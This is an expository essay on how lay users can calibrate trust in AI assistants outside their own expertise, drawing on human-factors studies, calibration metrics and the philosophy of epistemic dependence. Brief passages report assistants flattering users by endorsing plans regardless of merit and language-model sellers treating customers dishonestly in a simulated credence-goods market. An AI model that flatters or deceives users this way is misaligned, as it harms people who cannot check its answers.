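# Calibrating trust in general-purpose AI assistants outside one's own expertise

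## From expert systems for practitioners to assistants for everyone

General-purpose AI assistants answer questions in almost any field, and many people who ask cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Calibrating trust in an assistant means matching one's confidence in its answers to how often they are right. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this kind of trust for decades, mostly among pilots, technicians and other trained operators. Assistants raise the same problem for people with no training in the subject they ask about.

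One evening, a woman asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets and whether her tenancy agreement lets the landlord keep her deposit to pay for repainting. She also asks for a short script to rename and sort four thousand photographs. All three answers arrive within a minute or so, and they are clear and well organised. The first might leave out a danger, the second might describe another country's law, and the script might overwrite one photograph with another of the same name. She is not a pharmacist, a lawyer or a programmer, so nothing in the text would look wrong to her. She still has to decide whether to take the ibuprofen, write to the landlord and run the script.

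### Assistants, expert systems, trust and reliance

Here, an assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. An expert system is an older kind of program that applies stored rules to one narrow field, usually for people who already work in it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe such programs as reaching expert-level performance through explicit representations of knowledge, meaning knowledge that somebody has written down. For example, a fault-finding system might hold a rule that if a motor hums but does not turn, the next thing to test is the capacitor.

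The woman with the three questions is a lay user, meaning someone who uses an assistant outside their own expertise. Experts can be lay users too. A cardiologist is one when asking about the tenancy clause.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the answer. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Someone may doubt the script and run it anyway because she has no other way to sort the photographs. She may trust the answer about ibuprofen and still ring a pharmacist, because a mistake there would be more serious.

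Not everyone keeps the two separate. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of research on trust between soldiers and machines, defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and its ability to perform its tasks. It notes that some studies measure trust by watching whether people take a system's advice. Such a study would count the woman with the script as trusting it, when in fact she had run out of options.

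Over-reliance is acting on wrong answers, and under-reliance is failing to act on right ones. Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because it causes no visible accident, but it also does harm. For example, a tenant who ignores a correct answer about her deposit can lose it.

### Technicians and the fault-finding system

The worry that users might fail to catch a machine's mistakes is nearly as old as commercial expert systems. In the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods analyzed how designers of the time expected people to use these systems. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for, then accepts or overrides the solution it produces. Woods pointed out that this leaves the user with two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad solutions, since designers required only that the solutions usually be correct.

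Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can do the second job, and asked what level of expertise a person needs to recognise wrong output. He suggested that a user might notice that an output looks odd for that type of problem, remember that the machine tends to fail in this situation, or work out a solution independently and compare the two. All of these draw on knowledge of the field or long experience with the machine.

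Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) tested this arrangement in a study where technicians diagnosed faults in a piece of equipment with the help of an expert system. The program controlled the diagnosis and the technician fed it data. According to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), the partnership was very brittle. It handled the cases its designers had foreseen but broke down when the situation was new to the program, special conditions applied, the technician made a mistake in carrying out an instruction, or the program had a bug. In each case somebody had to notice that the session had gone wrong and correct it, which the program was poorly equipped to do.

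The technician could contribute an understanding of the equipment, which matters even when the instructions are correct. Woods and colleagues argue that following instructions always involves filling gaps, and that people fill them using their grasp of what a step is for and how the parts fit together. They cite an experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984) on assembling an electrical circuit. People made more errors when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the device's structure and function.

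Expertise did not prevent mistakes, however. The same review found two kinds of failure among nuclear plant operators using paper procedures in simulated and real emergencies. Some kept following the rules after circumstances had changed. Others correctly saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect. The second kind of failure shows that rightly doubting advice is not enough, because the operator also needs a better alternative.

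### Pilots and the flight-planning aid

A later experiment gives a closer view of how competent people come to accept a bad suggestion. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots' task was to decide what an aircraft should do when bad weather lay across its planned route. All of them had a computer display of weather, routes, fuel and arrival times. They differed in how much planning the computer did:

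- Ten pilots sketched their own routes on the map, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and altitude.
- Ten could also state limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- Ten had both of these tools, and in addition the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as each case began.

Each pilot worked through the same four cases, thinking aloud. The experimenters built the third case around a flaw in the route-finding program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program produced a route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms over Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged and closed the gap, so a route further west was clearly better.

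One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose the bad eastern route, as did three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw it automatically. With groups this small, the gap between one in ten and four in ten could easily arise by chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3), so this case alone does not establish that the automatic suggestion caused the errors. The first case provides firmer support. There the computer's route was reasonable, though it ran close to a storm. Nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes took it, compared with two of the ten who sketched, a statistically significant difference. Six of the sketchers swung wider to leave a margin in case the forecast was wrong.

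Session records show that the pilots with the automatic suggestion were still thinking about the problem. In the third case, nine of the ten explored detailed plans in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them planned the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. Seeing no other option, they returned to the route the computer had displayed at the start. One pilot who did this said at the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

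The pilots knew that forecasts fail, so they could have caught the error, but the task did not always prompt them to use that knowledge. A pilot who sketches a route leg by leg has to zoom in to choose each waypoint, and so sees how near the storm is. A pilot who looks over a finished route on a map of the whole country may never consider how near it is. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a rather shallow label. The term describes the outcome, accepting a bad suggestion, without explaining how a careful person came to accept it.

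The pilots would not have done better by ignoring the computer, either. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, which was the better choice. The fourth case had no single right answer. The northern route saved a little fuel, but the southern one kept further from a storm that was drifting north, and a third of the pilots thought the extra margin was worth the fuel. Some questions people ask assistants also have no single right answer. Whether to fight a landlord over a deposit, for example, depends partly on the law and partly on how much trouble the tenant is willing to take on.

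The experimenters found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of his flying experience. Among people who all knew the field, more knowledge did not obviously give more protection. But all 30 pilots could have explained what was wrong with the eastern route if someone had pointed to it, whereas the woman could not have explained what was wrong with her script.

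### What changed with assistants

The most obvious change is in who uses the systems. Expert systems and planning aids were given to professionals, so studies recruited professionals. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports a second experiment with the same flight planner, this time with 27 airline dispatchers instead of pilots. Anyone with a phone can use a general-purpose assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. In its sample of conversations, 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care and 4.2% concerned computer programming. Its classification had no separate category for law. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so even a 4% share comes to several hundred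 million messages. Not all of these come from lay users, since many of the programming questions must come from programmers.

Most of the checks that Woods listed are unavailable to a lay user. She cannot work out her own answer about the drug interaction to compare with the assistant's, since if she could, she would have had little reason to ask. She also doesn't know what a normal answer looks like, so she is unlikely to notice an abnormal one. The pilots failed when the display did not prompt them to use what they knew, so a better display could help them. Layton and colleagues proposed several, such as one that shows the best route on each side of a storm. It is less clear how a better display would help someone who has no relevant knowledge to use.

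The range of questions has also widened, from one field to nearly all of them. A technician who used the same fault-finding system every day could learn where it tended to fail, and its limits were easy to see because a program with rules about motors could not answer questions about tenancy. An assistant answers questions about motors, tenancy and ibuprofen in the same window and in much the same style, so the user does not see when she has moved from a subject it handles well to one it handles badly. Good experience with one subject may be some evidence of how well it handles another, but it is hard to say how much, and she cannot tell by inspecting the answers.

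Assistants also present their advice differently from expert systems. In the consultations that Woods described, the program asked a series of questions and then gave something like a list of possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each. Woods observed that these figures often supported only a ranking, although the display presented the differences between them as meaningful. Still, users could see from them that the program's output was uncertain. An assistant usually replies in fluent prose, so any doubt has to come across in the wording.

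Conversation also shifts the lead from the system to the user. An expert system asked for the facts it needed from a fixed list. An assistant can ask follow-up questions, but it has no such list, and the user generally decides what to mention. A lay user may not know that her kidney function or the date on her lease matters. But the change has benefits too. Woods cited studies of advice between people in which the unsatisfactory encounters were those the adviser tightly controlled, asking for specific facts and then giving a solution with little explanation of how it was reached. A lay user can at least ask an assistant to explain its answer as often as she likes.

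Conversing with an assistant may also change how users see their own role. Woods noted that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility for it. Someone who consults an assistant in ordinary language and gets a considerate reply may treat the assistant the same way. But the assistant is not accountable for its answers as a pharmacist is, and the user still bears the consequences if an answer is wrong.

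Most research on trust in machines predates these changes. Konaev and colleagues observed in 2021 that much of it concerned automated systems or traditional expert systems, with notably less on newer forms of AI. Applying this research to assistants raises two questions. The first is how people can match their trust to an assistant's reliability when they cannot judge its answers, as the pilots and technicians could, if imperfectly. The second is whether people come to an assistant expecting a machine that does not make mistakes. Earlier research on automation described a perfect automation schema, in which people expect a machine to perform almost without error and lose trust sharply once they see it fail. But assistants chat, apologise and express doubt much as people do, which may have led users to expect something closer to a knowledgeable person, who is sometimes wrong and whom they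 forgive for it.

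## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Suppose the woman with the three questions goes on to ask a hundred, and the assistant gets 80 of them right. If she is 80% confident in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But her confidence doesn't help her tell which 20 answers are wrong. To do that, she also needs discrimination, the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

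A lay user can be calibrated without understanding any of the answers if she knows how often the assistant is right on questions like hers. To discriminate between right and wrong answers, she needs some clue that varies from one answer to the next and tends to accompany correct ones.

### A worked example

This woman is user A, and three other hypothetical users receive the same 100 answers. User B is 90% confident in 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% confident in the other 20, of which 8 are right. User C is 95% confident in everything. User D is 60% confident in each of the 80 right answers and 55% confident in each of the 20 wrong ones. All four act on an answer when their confidence in it is above 50%.

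Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share of right answers at each level of confidence, averaged over all the answers. The Brier score also depends on discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the user's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. For user A, each of the 80 right answers adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the 20 wrong ones adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 16, which gives a Brier score of 0.16 over the 100 answers.

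| User | Calibration error | Brier score | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 15 points | 0.1825 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 43 points | 0.1885 | 20 | 0 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A acts on all 20 wrong answers and B on only 8. B also passes over 8 right answers, but still makes 84 good decisions to A's 80. C is overconfident and has a worse Brier score than A, but acts on the same answers.

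D separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but has the worst Brier score. Raising D's cut-off from 50% to 57% would lead D to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Changing the cut-off wouldn't help A or C pick out the wrong answers, because each is equally confident in every answer.

For this assistant, anyone's Brier score equals 0.16, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2 and depends only on the assistant's proportions of right and wrong answers. C's penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225, and B's credit is 0.04. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones gets no credit, so the best score they can get is 0.16, however carefully they set their confidence.

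The 50% cut-off is a simplification. If acting on a wrong answer does L units of harm and ignoring a right one does G, then acting is worthwhile when confidence exceeds L / (L + G). If L is 17 and G is 3, which might suit a question about medicines, the cut-off is 85%. A acts on nothing and suffers 240 units of harm by ignoring 80 right answers. C acts on everything and suffers 340 units, while B suffers 160. C's overconfidence did no harm at the 50% cut-off, but it does here because 85% lies between C's actual confidence of 95% and the 80% C should have.

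Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, study AI models as the trusting party. They define calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, so even a reliable partner's work may need checking when an error would be severe.

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish their confidence in an answer from the cut-off for relying on it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people about their experience with ChatGPT. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The assistant is equally likely to be right in both cases, unless the important questions are also harder, so only the cut-off should change.

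### Resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See use the terms resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system's capabilities. Resolution is how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. Suppose an assistant is right 96% of the time about code and 64% of the time about tenancy law. A user whose confidence is 82% for code and 78% for tenancy law has poor resolution. But if she asks about each subject equally often, her average confidence matches the assistant's average accuracy of 80%.

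Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects what each function can do, and high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including changes that come with a new situation. An assistant has no separate module for a subject such as tenancy law, so the subject of the question is probably the closest equivalent to a function.

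Discrimination applies the same idea to single answers. A user who learned to be 96% confident about code and 64% confident about law would be slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones over the whole set, and her Brier score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.134. But she would be no better at this than before within tenancy law.

Researchers use these words inconsistently. *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* uses "resolution" for the extent to which people assign right and wrong answers to different levels of confidence, which is discrimination in the sense used here. The people in that experiment were underconfident overall but had moderate resolution, so people can misjudge their overall accuracy and still have some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), in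 which 225 people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons, treats calibration as adjusting trust when the automation's capabilities change, which is closer to what Lee and See call resolution.

### Answers before and after advice

Many experimenters look at what people do with advice and do not ask how confident they are. The obvious measure is how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone who follows right advice may simply have agreed with it already. They therefore have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again, and they compute two ratios:

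- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switches at random 30% of the time scores 0.3 and 0.7. None of these people distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice, so their two scores add up to 1. The sum is above 1 when a person switches more often after correct advice than after incorrect advice.

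In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advising program was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the program's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

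Without highlighting, people mostly stuck to their first answer, whatever the program advised. They switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the resulting 71.9% self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar switching rates make this doubtful. With highlighting, people switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, which suggests they could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

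Other experiments confirm that a single ratio can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped people tell wrong advice from right.

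The labels vary here too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three schemes' labels for when a person starts out wrong, receives right advice and follows it: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

A before-and-after measure needs a first answer, and the woman had none about ibuprofen. An experimenter could make her guess, but this would reveal little about what she would have done without the assistant, which was probably to ring a pharmacist. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that guessing first may also change how people treat the advice, either by reducing over-reliance or by anchoring them to their first answer. They suggest estimating the first answer from people who did the same task unaided, but this too assumes that people like her would have an answer.

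Both ratios also exclude cases where the person's initial answer matches the program's. If the woman guesses wrong and the assistant gives the same wrong answer, she acts on it and neither ratio changes. For lay users, it seems better to measure the share of right answers they act on and the share of wrong ones. This simpler measure can count mere agreement as following the assistant, but that matters little when the user had no view beforehand. In the worked example, B acts on 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, while A acts on all 100.

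### Stated trust and actual reliance

Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the program, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so anyone who looked only at the questionnaire would have missed the nine-point difference in AI reliance. People who reported more trust were somewhat more likely to switch to the program's advice both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their trust did not help them choose when to follow it.

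Other studies find a moderate link between attitude and behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared scores on a trust questionnaire with d′, which here measures how well people separate good advice from bad. The correlation was 0.36 overall and practically zero in one of the three experimental groups.

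A more basic problem with questionnaires is that a trust score of, say, 4.45 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. The researcher also has to know how often the system was right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes this point and, having no measure of the system's performance, asks users to judge their own calibration. But overconfident users are likely to think their confidence is about right.

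*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, a study of older Chinese adults, subtracts a verification score from a reliance score and calls the result trust calibration. Adding safety features to a chat interface shifted the average from 0.29 to −0.29, towards verification. However, the answers participants saw contained no errors, so the study cannot show whether the extra caution was warranted, which is why it describes the index as exploratory.

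### Calibration and performance

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, found only a minimal association between people's calibration and how well they did a task or detected the failures of an automated aid, although researchers have often assumed that calibrated users perform better. The aid's reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some people and fell from 95% to 80% for others.

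This is less surprising given that users A and C make the same decisions despite differing in calibration. Someone who would be right less than 80% of the time unaided, and who cannot spot the aid's errors, does best to follow it at all four levels of reliability, so knowing which level applies would change few of their choices. Detecting individual failures takes discrimination, which even a perfectly calibrated person can lack. The result is therefore weak evidence against the value of calibration in general. Calibration would matter more where the cut-off for acting fell within the range of reliability.

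### When the assistant is right 99% of the time

Now suppose the assistant improves until 99% of its answers are right, and the woman accepts every answer with complete confidence. Her calibration error is one percentage point and her Brier score is 0.01, both close to perfect. If she asks 20 questions a week, she acts on about ten wrong answers a year, with no warning of any of them.

One could argue that she is doing the right thing. Schemmer and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2008), who held that always relying on automation that is right 99% of the time would be appropriate for a person who is right 50% of the time. If she cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones, refusing 500 of every 10,000 at random would avoid about 5 wrong answers and lose about 495 right ones.

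The reply is weaker when the stakes are high. If acting on a wrong answer is 200 times as bad as ignoring a right one, she should act only when her confidence is above about 99.5%, so 99% alone is not enough. She acts anyway because she is 100% confident rather than 99%, so a calibration error of one point, which looks trivial as an average, changes her decision.

The errors may also follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can pick out, from systematic ones, which people may learn to recognise. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 routine questions with 99.9% accuracy and 1,000 unusual ones with 90% accuracy. It is right 99% of the time overall, but 100 of its 110 errors are on the unusual questions. A user who knew which kind she was asking could take extra care over one answer in eleven and cover most of the errors. But she might need some knowledge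 of the field to recognise an unusual question.

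## What it means to be unable to judge an answer

People who say they cannot judge an answer may mean that they could not have produced it, that they would not recognise a right one on reading it, or that they cannot check it with reasonable effort. Someone can be in one of these positions without being in the others. For example, a person who cannot finish a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, columns and boxes, and making sure the printed digits are unchanged. She can judge the solution even though she could not have produced it and did not see at a glance that it was right, because the check is quick and needs no skill.

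Most questions that people bring to an assistant are less convenient.

| Answer | Could she produce it? | Would she recognise a right one? | Can she check it at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished sudoku | Perhaps not | Not at a glance | Yes, completely |
| Program that runs but is insecure | No | No | Whether it runs, but not whether it is secure |
| Diagnosis | No | Partly, since she knows her symptoms | Sometimes, with a test or a second doctor |
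| Contract clause | No | What it says, but not how a court would treat it | Only if a lawyer's fee is small beside the stakes |
| Translation into a language she cannot read | No | No | Roughly by translating it back, or well by asking a speaker |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a booking form for her website, and the form takes bookings as she asked. It might also pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so that an attacker could type a command in place of a name. Ordinary visitors would never notice the difference between this form and a secure one. Trying out the form therefore tests the features she thought to ask for but not its security.

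Getting better does little to prove the diagnosis was right, because many illnesses clear up whatever the patient does. The contract clause may be in plain English and still be void under a statute she has never heard of, and she will find out only if there is a dispute. Translating the letter back into her own language would probably expose a missing sentence or "not", but could easily fail to show that the letter is rude, which a friend who speaks the language could tell her in a minute.

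How much time or money it is reasonable to spend checking an answer depends on the stakes. In the earlier example about medicines, wrong answers were so harmful that the woman did better to ignore every answer, at an average loss of 2.4 units each. A check that always revealed the truth would therefore be worth up to 2.4 units to her. The effort of ringing a pharmacist is probably smaller than that, but an hour with a lawyer over a small deposit might cost more than it is worth. The same limit applies to experts, and a programmer who could find the flaw in the booking form may not think it worth an afternoon.

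### Epistemic dependence

Philosophers call reliance on what other people know epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists four ways a layman can fall short of an expert. The layman has not done the inquiry that supports the expert's belief, and he may lack the competence to do it. He may also be unable to assess the expert's evidence, or even to understand it. The first two limit his ability to produce an answer, and the last two limit his ability to recognise a right one. The main way of checking that Hardwig considers is asking other experts, which he says only extends the dependence.

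Hardwig nevertheless argues that deferring to experts is usually rational. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, B has good reasons to believe it too. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

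This argument applies only partly to assistants. B's good reasons are reasons to think that A has carried out a sustained inquiry, and it is debatable whether an assistant has done that or has reasons for anything. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) notes that some philosophers require an epistemic authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons, while others require only that it be better placed than the user to provide reliable knowledge. An assistant could meet the second requirement, which seems more useful here because the woman wants to know whether to take the tablet. But she would still need reason to think the assistant is reliable on questions like hers.

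*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when its users understand well enough what it can and cannot do. People understand calculators this well, but few lay users know enough about what an assistant can and cannot do when it gives legal advice. Hardwig accepts that laymen cannot rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are. He also thinks that asking the right questions will expose only the more obvious quacks.

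### Answers as credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. People can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, but have to try experience goods, such as wine (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use.

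Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a mechanic who replaces an engine when a small adjustment would have fixed the problem. The car runs either way, so the owner does not notice. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, write that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

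An assistant's answers fall into all of these categories. The sudoku solution is a search good. The script that sorts photographs is an experience good, and she would be wise to try it on copies first. The contract clause and the security of the booking form are closer to credence goods.

The ibuprofen answer can be a credence good whether the assistant approves the combination or warns against it. If the assistant says the combination is safe and she feels well afterwards, the answer may have been right, or the harm may be rare or slow to appear. If it wrongly warns her off, she takes something else and, as with the needless engine, nothing goes wrong afterwards to reveal the mistake. A user may therefore get some feedback about answers that were too permissive and almost none about answers that were too cautious.

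The economic literature is mostly about sellers who exploit their customers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. An assistant usually has nothing to sell, so unintentional error is a more common worry than exploitation. However, customers who cannot judge a service get some protection from warranties, professional oaths and rules that keep doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe, while an assistant's users get much less.

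### What a piece of evidence is worth

Since she cannot assess the answer directly, the woman needs some other evidence that it is right. The rule for weighing such evidence comes from probability theory:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the answer is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. An assistant that is right about 80 questions in 100 starts with odds of 4 to 1. If 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong answers are fluent, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a fluent answer leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Out of 100 answers, 76 would be fluent and right and 19 would be fluent and wrong, which is the same 4 to 1.

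If she believed that fluency was three times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, she would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. The assistant would still be right only 80% of the time, so she would be overconfident by 12 percentage points. To use a sign well, she needs at least a rough idea of its likelihood ratio, which is harder to find than the sign itself. A later section covers the empirical question of which surface signs do vary with correctness.

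### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think that the expert's are good, so he thinks Hardwig is too quick to treat a layman's trust as blind. He names five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A user with one assistant needs to know how far to trust a single advisor, rather than which of two to trust, but the same sources apply. Track records carry over best from human experts to an AI assistant, and the manner of an argument carries over worst.

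Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to assess. Even when most of a debate between two experts is esoteric, a novice can notice that one answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as some evidence of the first expert's greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. An assistant replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, so its users can take this as almost no evidence of expertise. Asking for its reasoning may not help much either. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible explanation for an answer they would have given anyway.

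The exoteric parts of an answer, those a lay user can check, are more useful. If an assistant says that a user's lease requires written notice, she can read the lease. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that attributes an application deadline to an agency's "official notice" without showing it. With a link to the notice, a lay user could check the deadline. The paper also mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US court sanctioned lawyers for submitting fictitious cases generated by an AI system. A lay user can often find out whether a case exists, even if she can't tell whether it supports the argument.

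A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes the principle behind this example and argues that a non-independent opinion can sometimes add weight. This could happen, for example, if the followers had chosen their guru for good reasons. It is hard to see an equivalent among language models, which do not choose the text they learn from.

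Suppose a second assistant agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so agreement raises the odds that the first is right from 4 to 1 (80%) to 6 to 1 (about 86%). This gain is probably smaller than most people would expect from a second opinion.

Several studies suggest that assistants share many of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models partly explain the vote's lower score, so the result does not show that agreement is worthless. Consulting an assistant from another company may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges of other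 models' responses and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The problem may also grow as assistants improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement in the errors of more accurate models.

Most clients don't have to assess a lawyer's advice because they can rely on the lawyer's credentials. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, point out that lawyers are licensed, have ethical duties, and may be liable if their advice is wrong. They found no official equivalent for AI assistants, though some of the Reddit users they studied asked an online community to check the assistants' advice.

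The nearest substitute is a published test, such as the one in the Colombian study. A Colombian who used the best of those models could start from odds of about 9.5 to 1, provided her question resembled the ones in the test. That condition matters because we may learn less from an assistant's exam result than from a person's. We know roughly what else a person who passed the bar exam can do. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence in each domain before AI systems take on specialised roles, which would make test results more like a licence.

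An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations were unfavourable, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable report sponsored by a drug company is weak evidence because company-sponsored reports are rarely unfavourable. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that tends to flatter. If it would have endorsed a novice's plan to fight her landlord whether or not the plan was sound, its endorsement gives her no reason to think the plan is sound.

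An assistant's interests are harder to identify than a salesman's. The assistant earns no commission, but the company behind it may have several aims, and a business that builds a service on it may add its own. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated credence goods markets with language models as the sellers and varied the goals they were given. In one set of simulations, only the model told to value efficiency treated customers honestly. Even a model told to dislike inequality often sold the cheap treatment to customers with a big problem. Users generally cannot see such instructions, so knowing about an assistant's interests will usually support general caution but seldom help them judge a particular answer.

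Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best source, although it is not obvious how a novice could compile one. His solution is that novices can sometimes check a statement later, even if they could not assess it when it was made. He imagines someone predicting a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not have assessed the prediction, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day could. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair worked. Such a success can be strong evidence of expertise, because there are so many possible repairs that a guess would rarely work.

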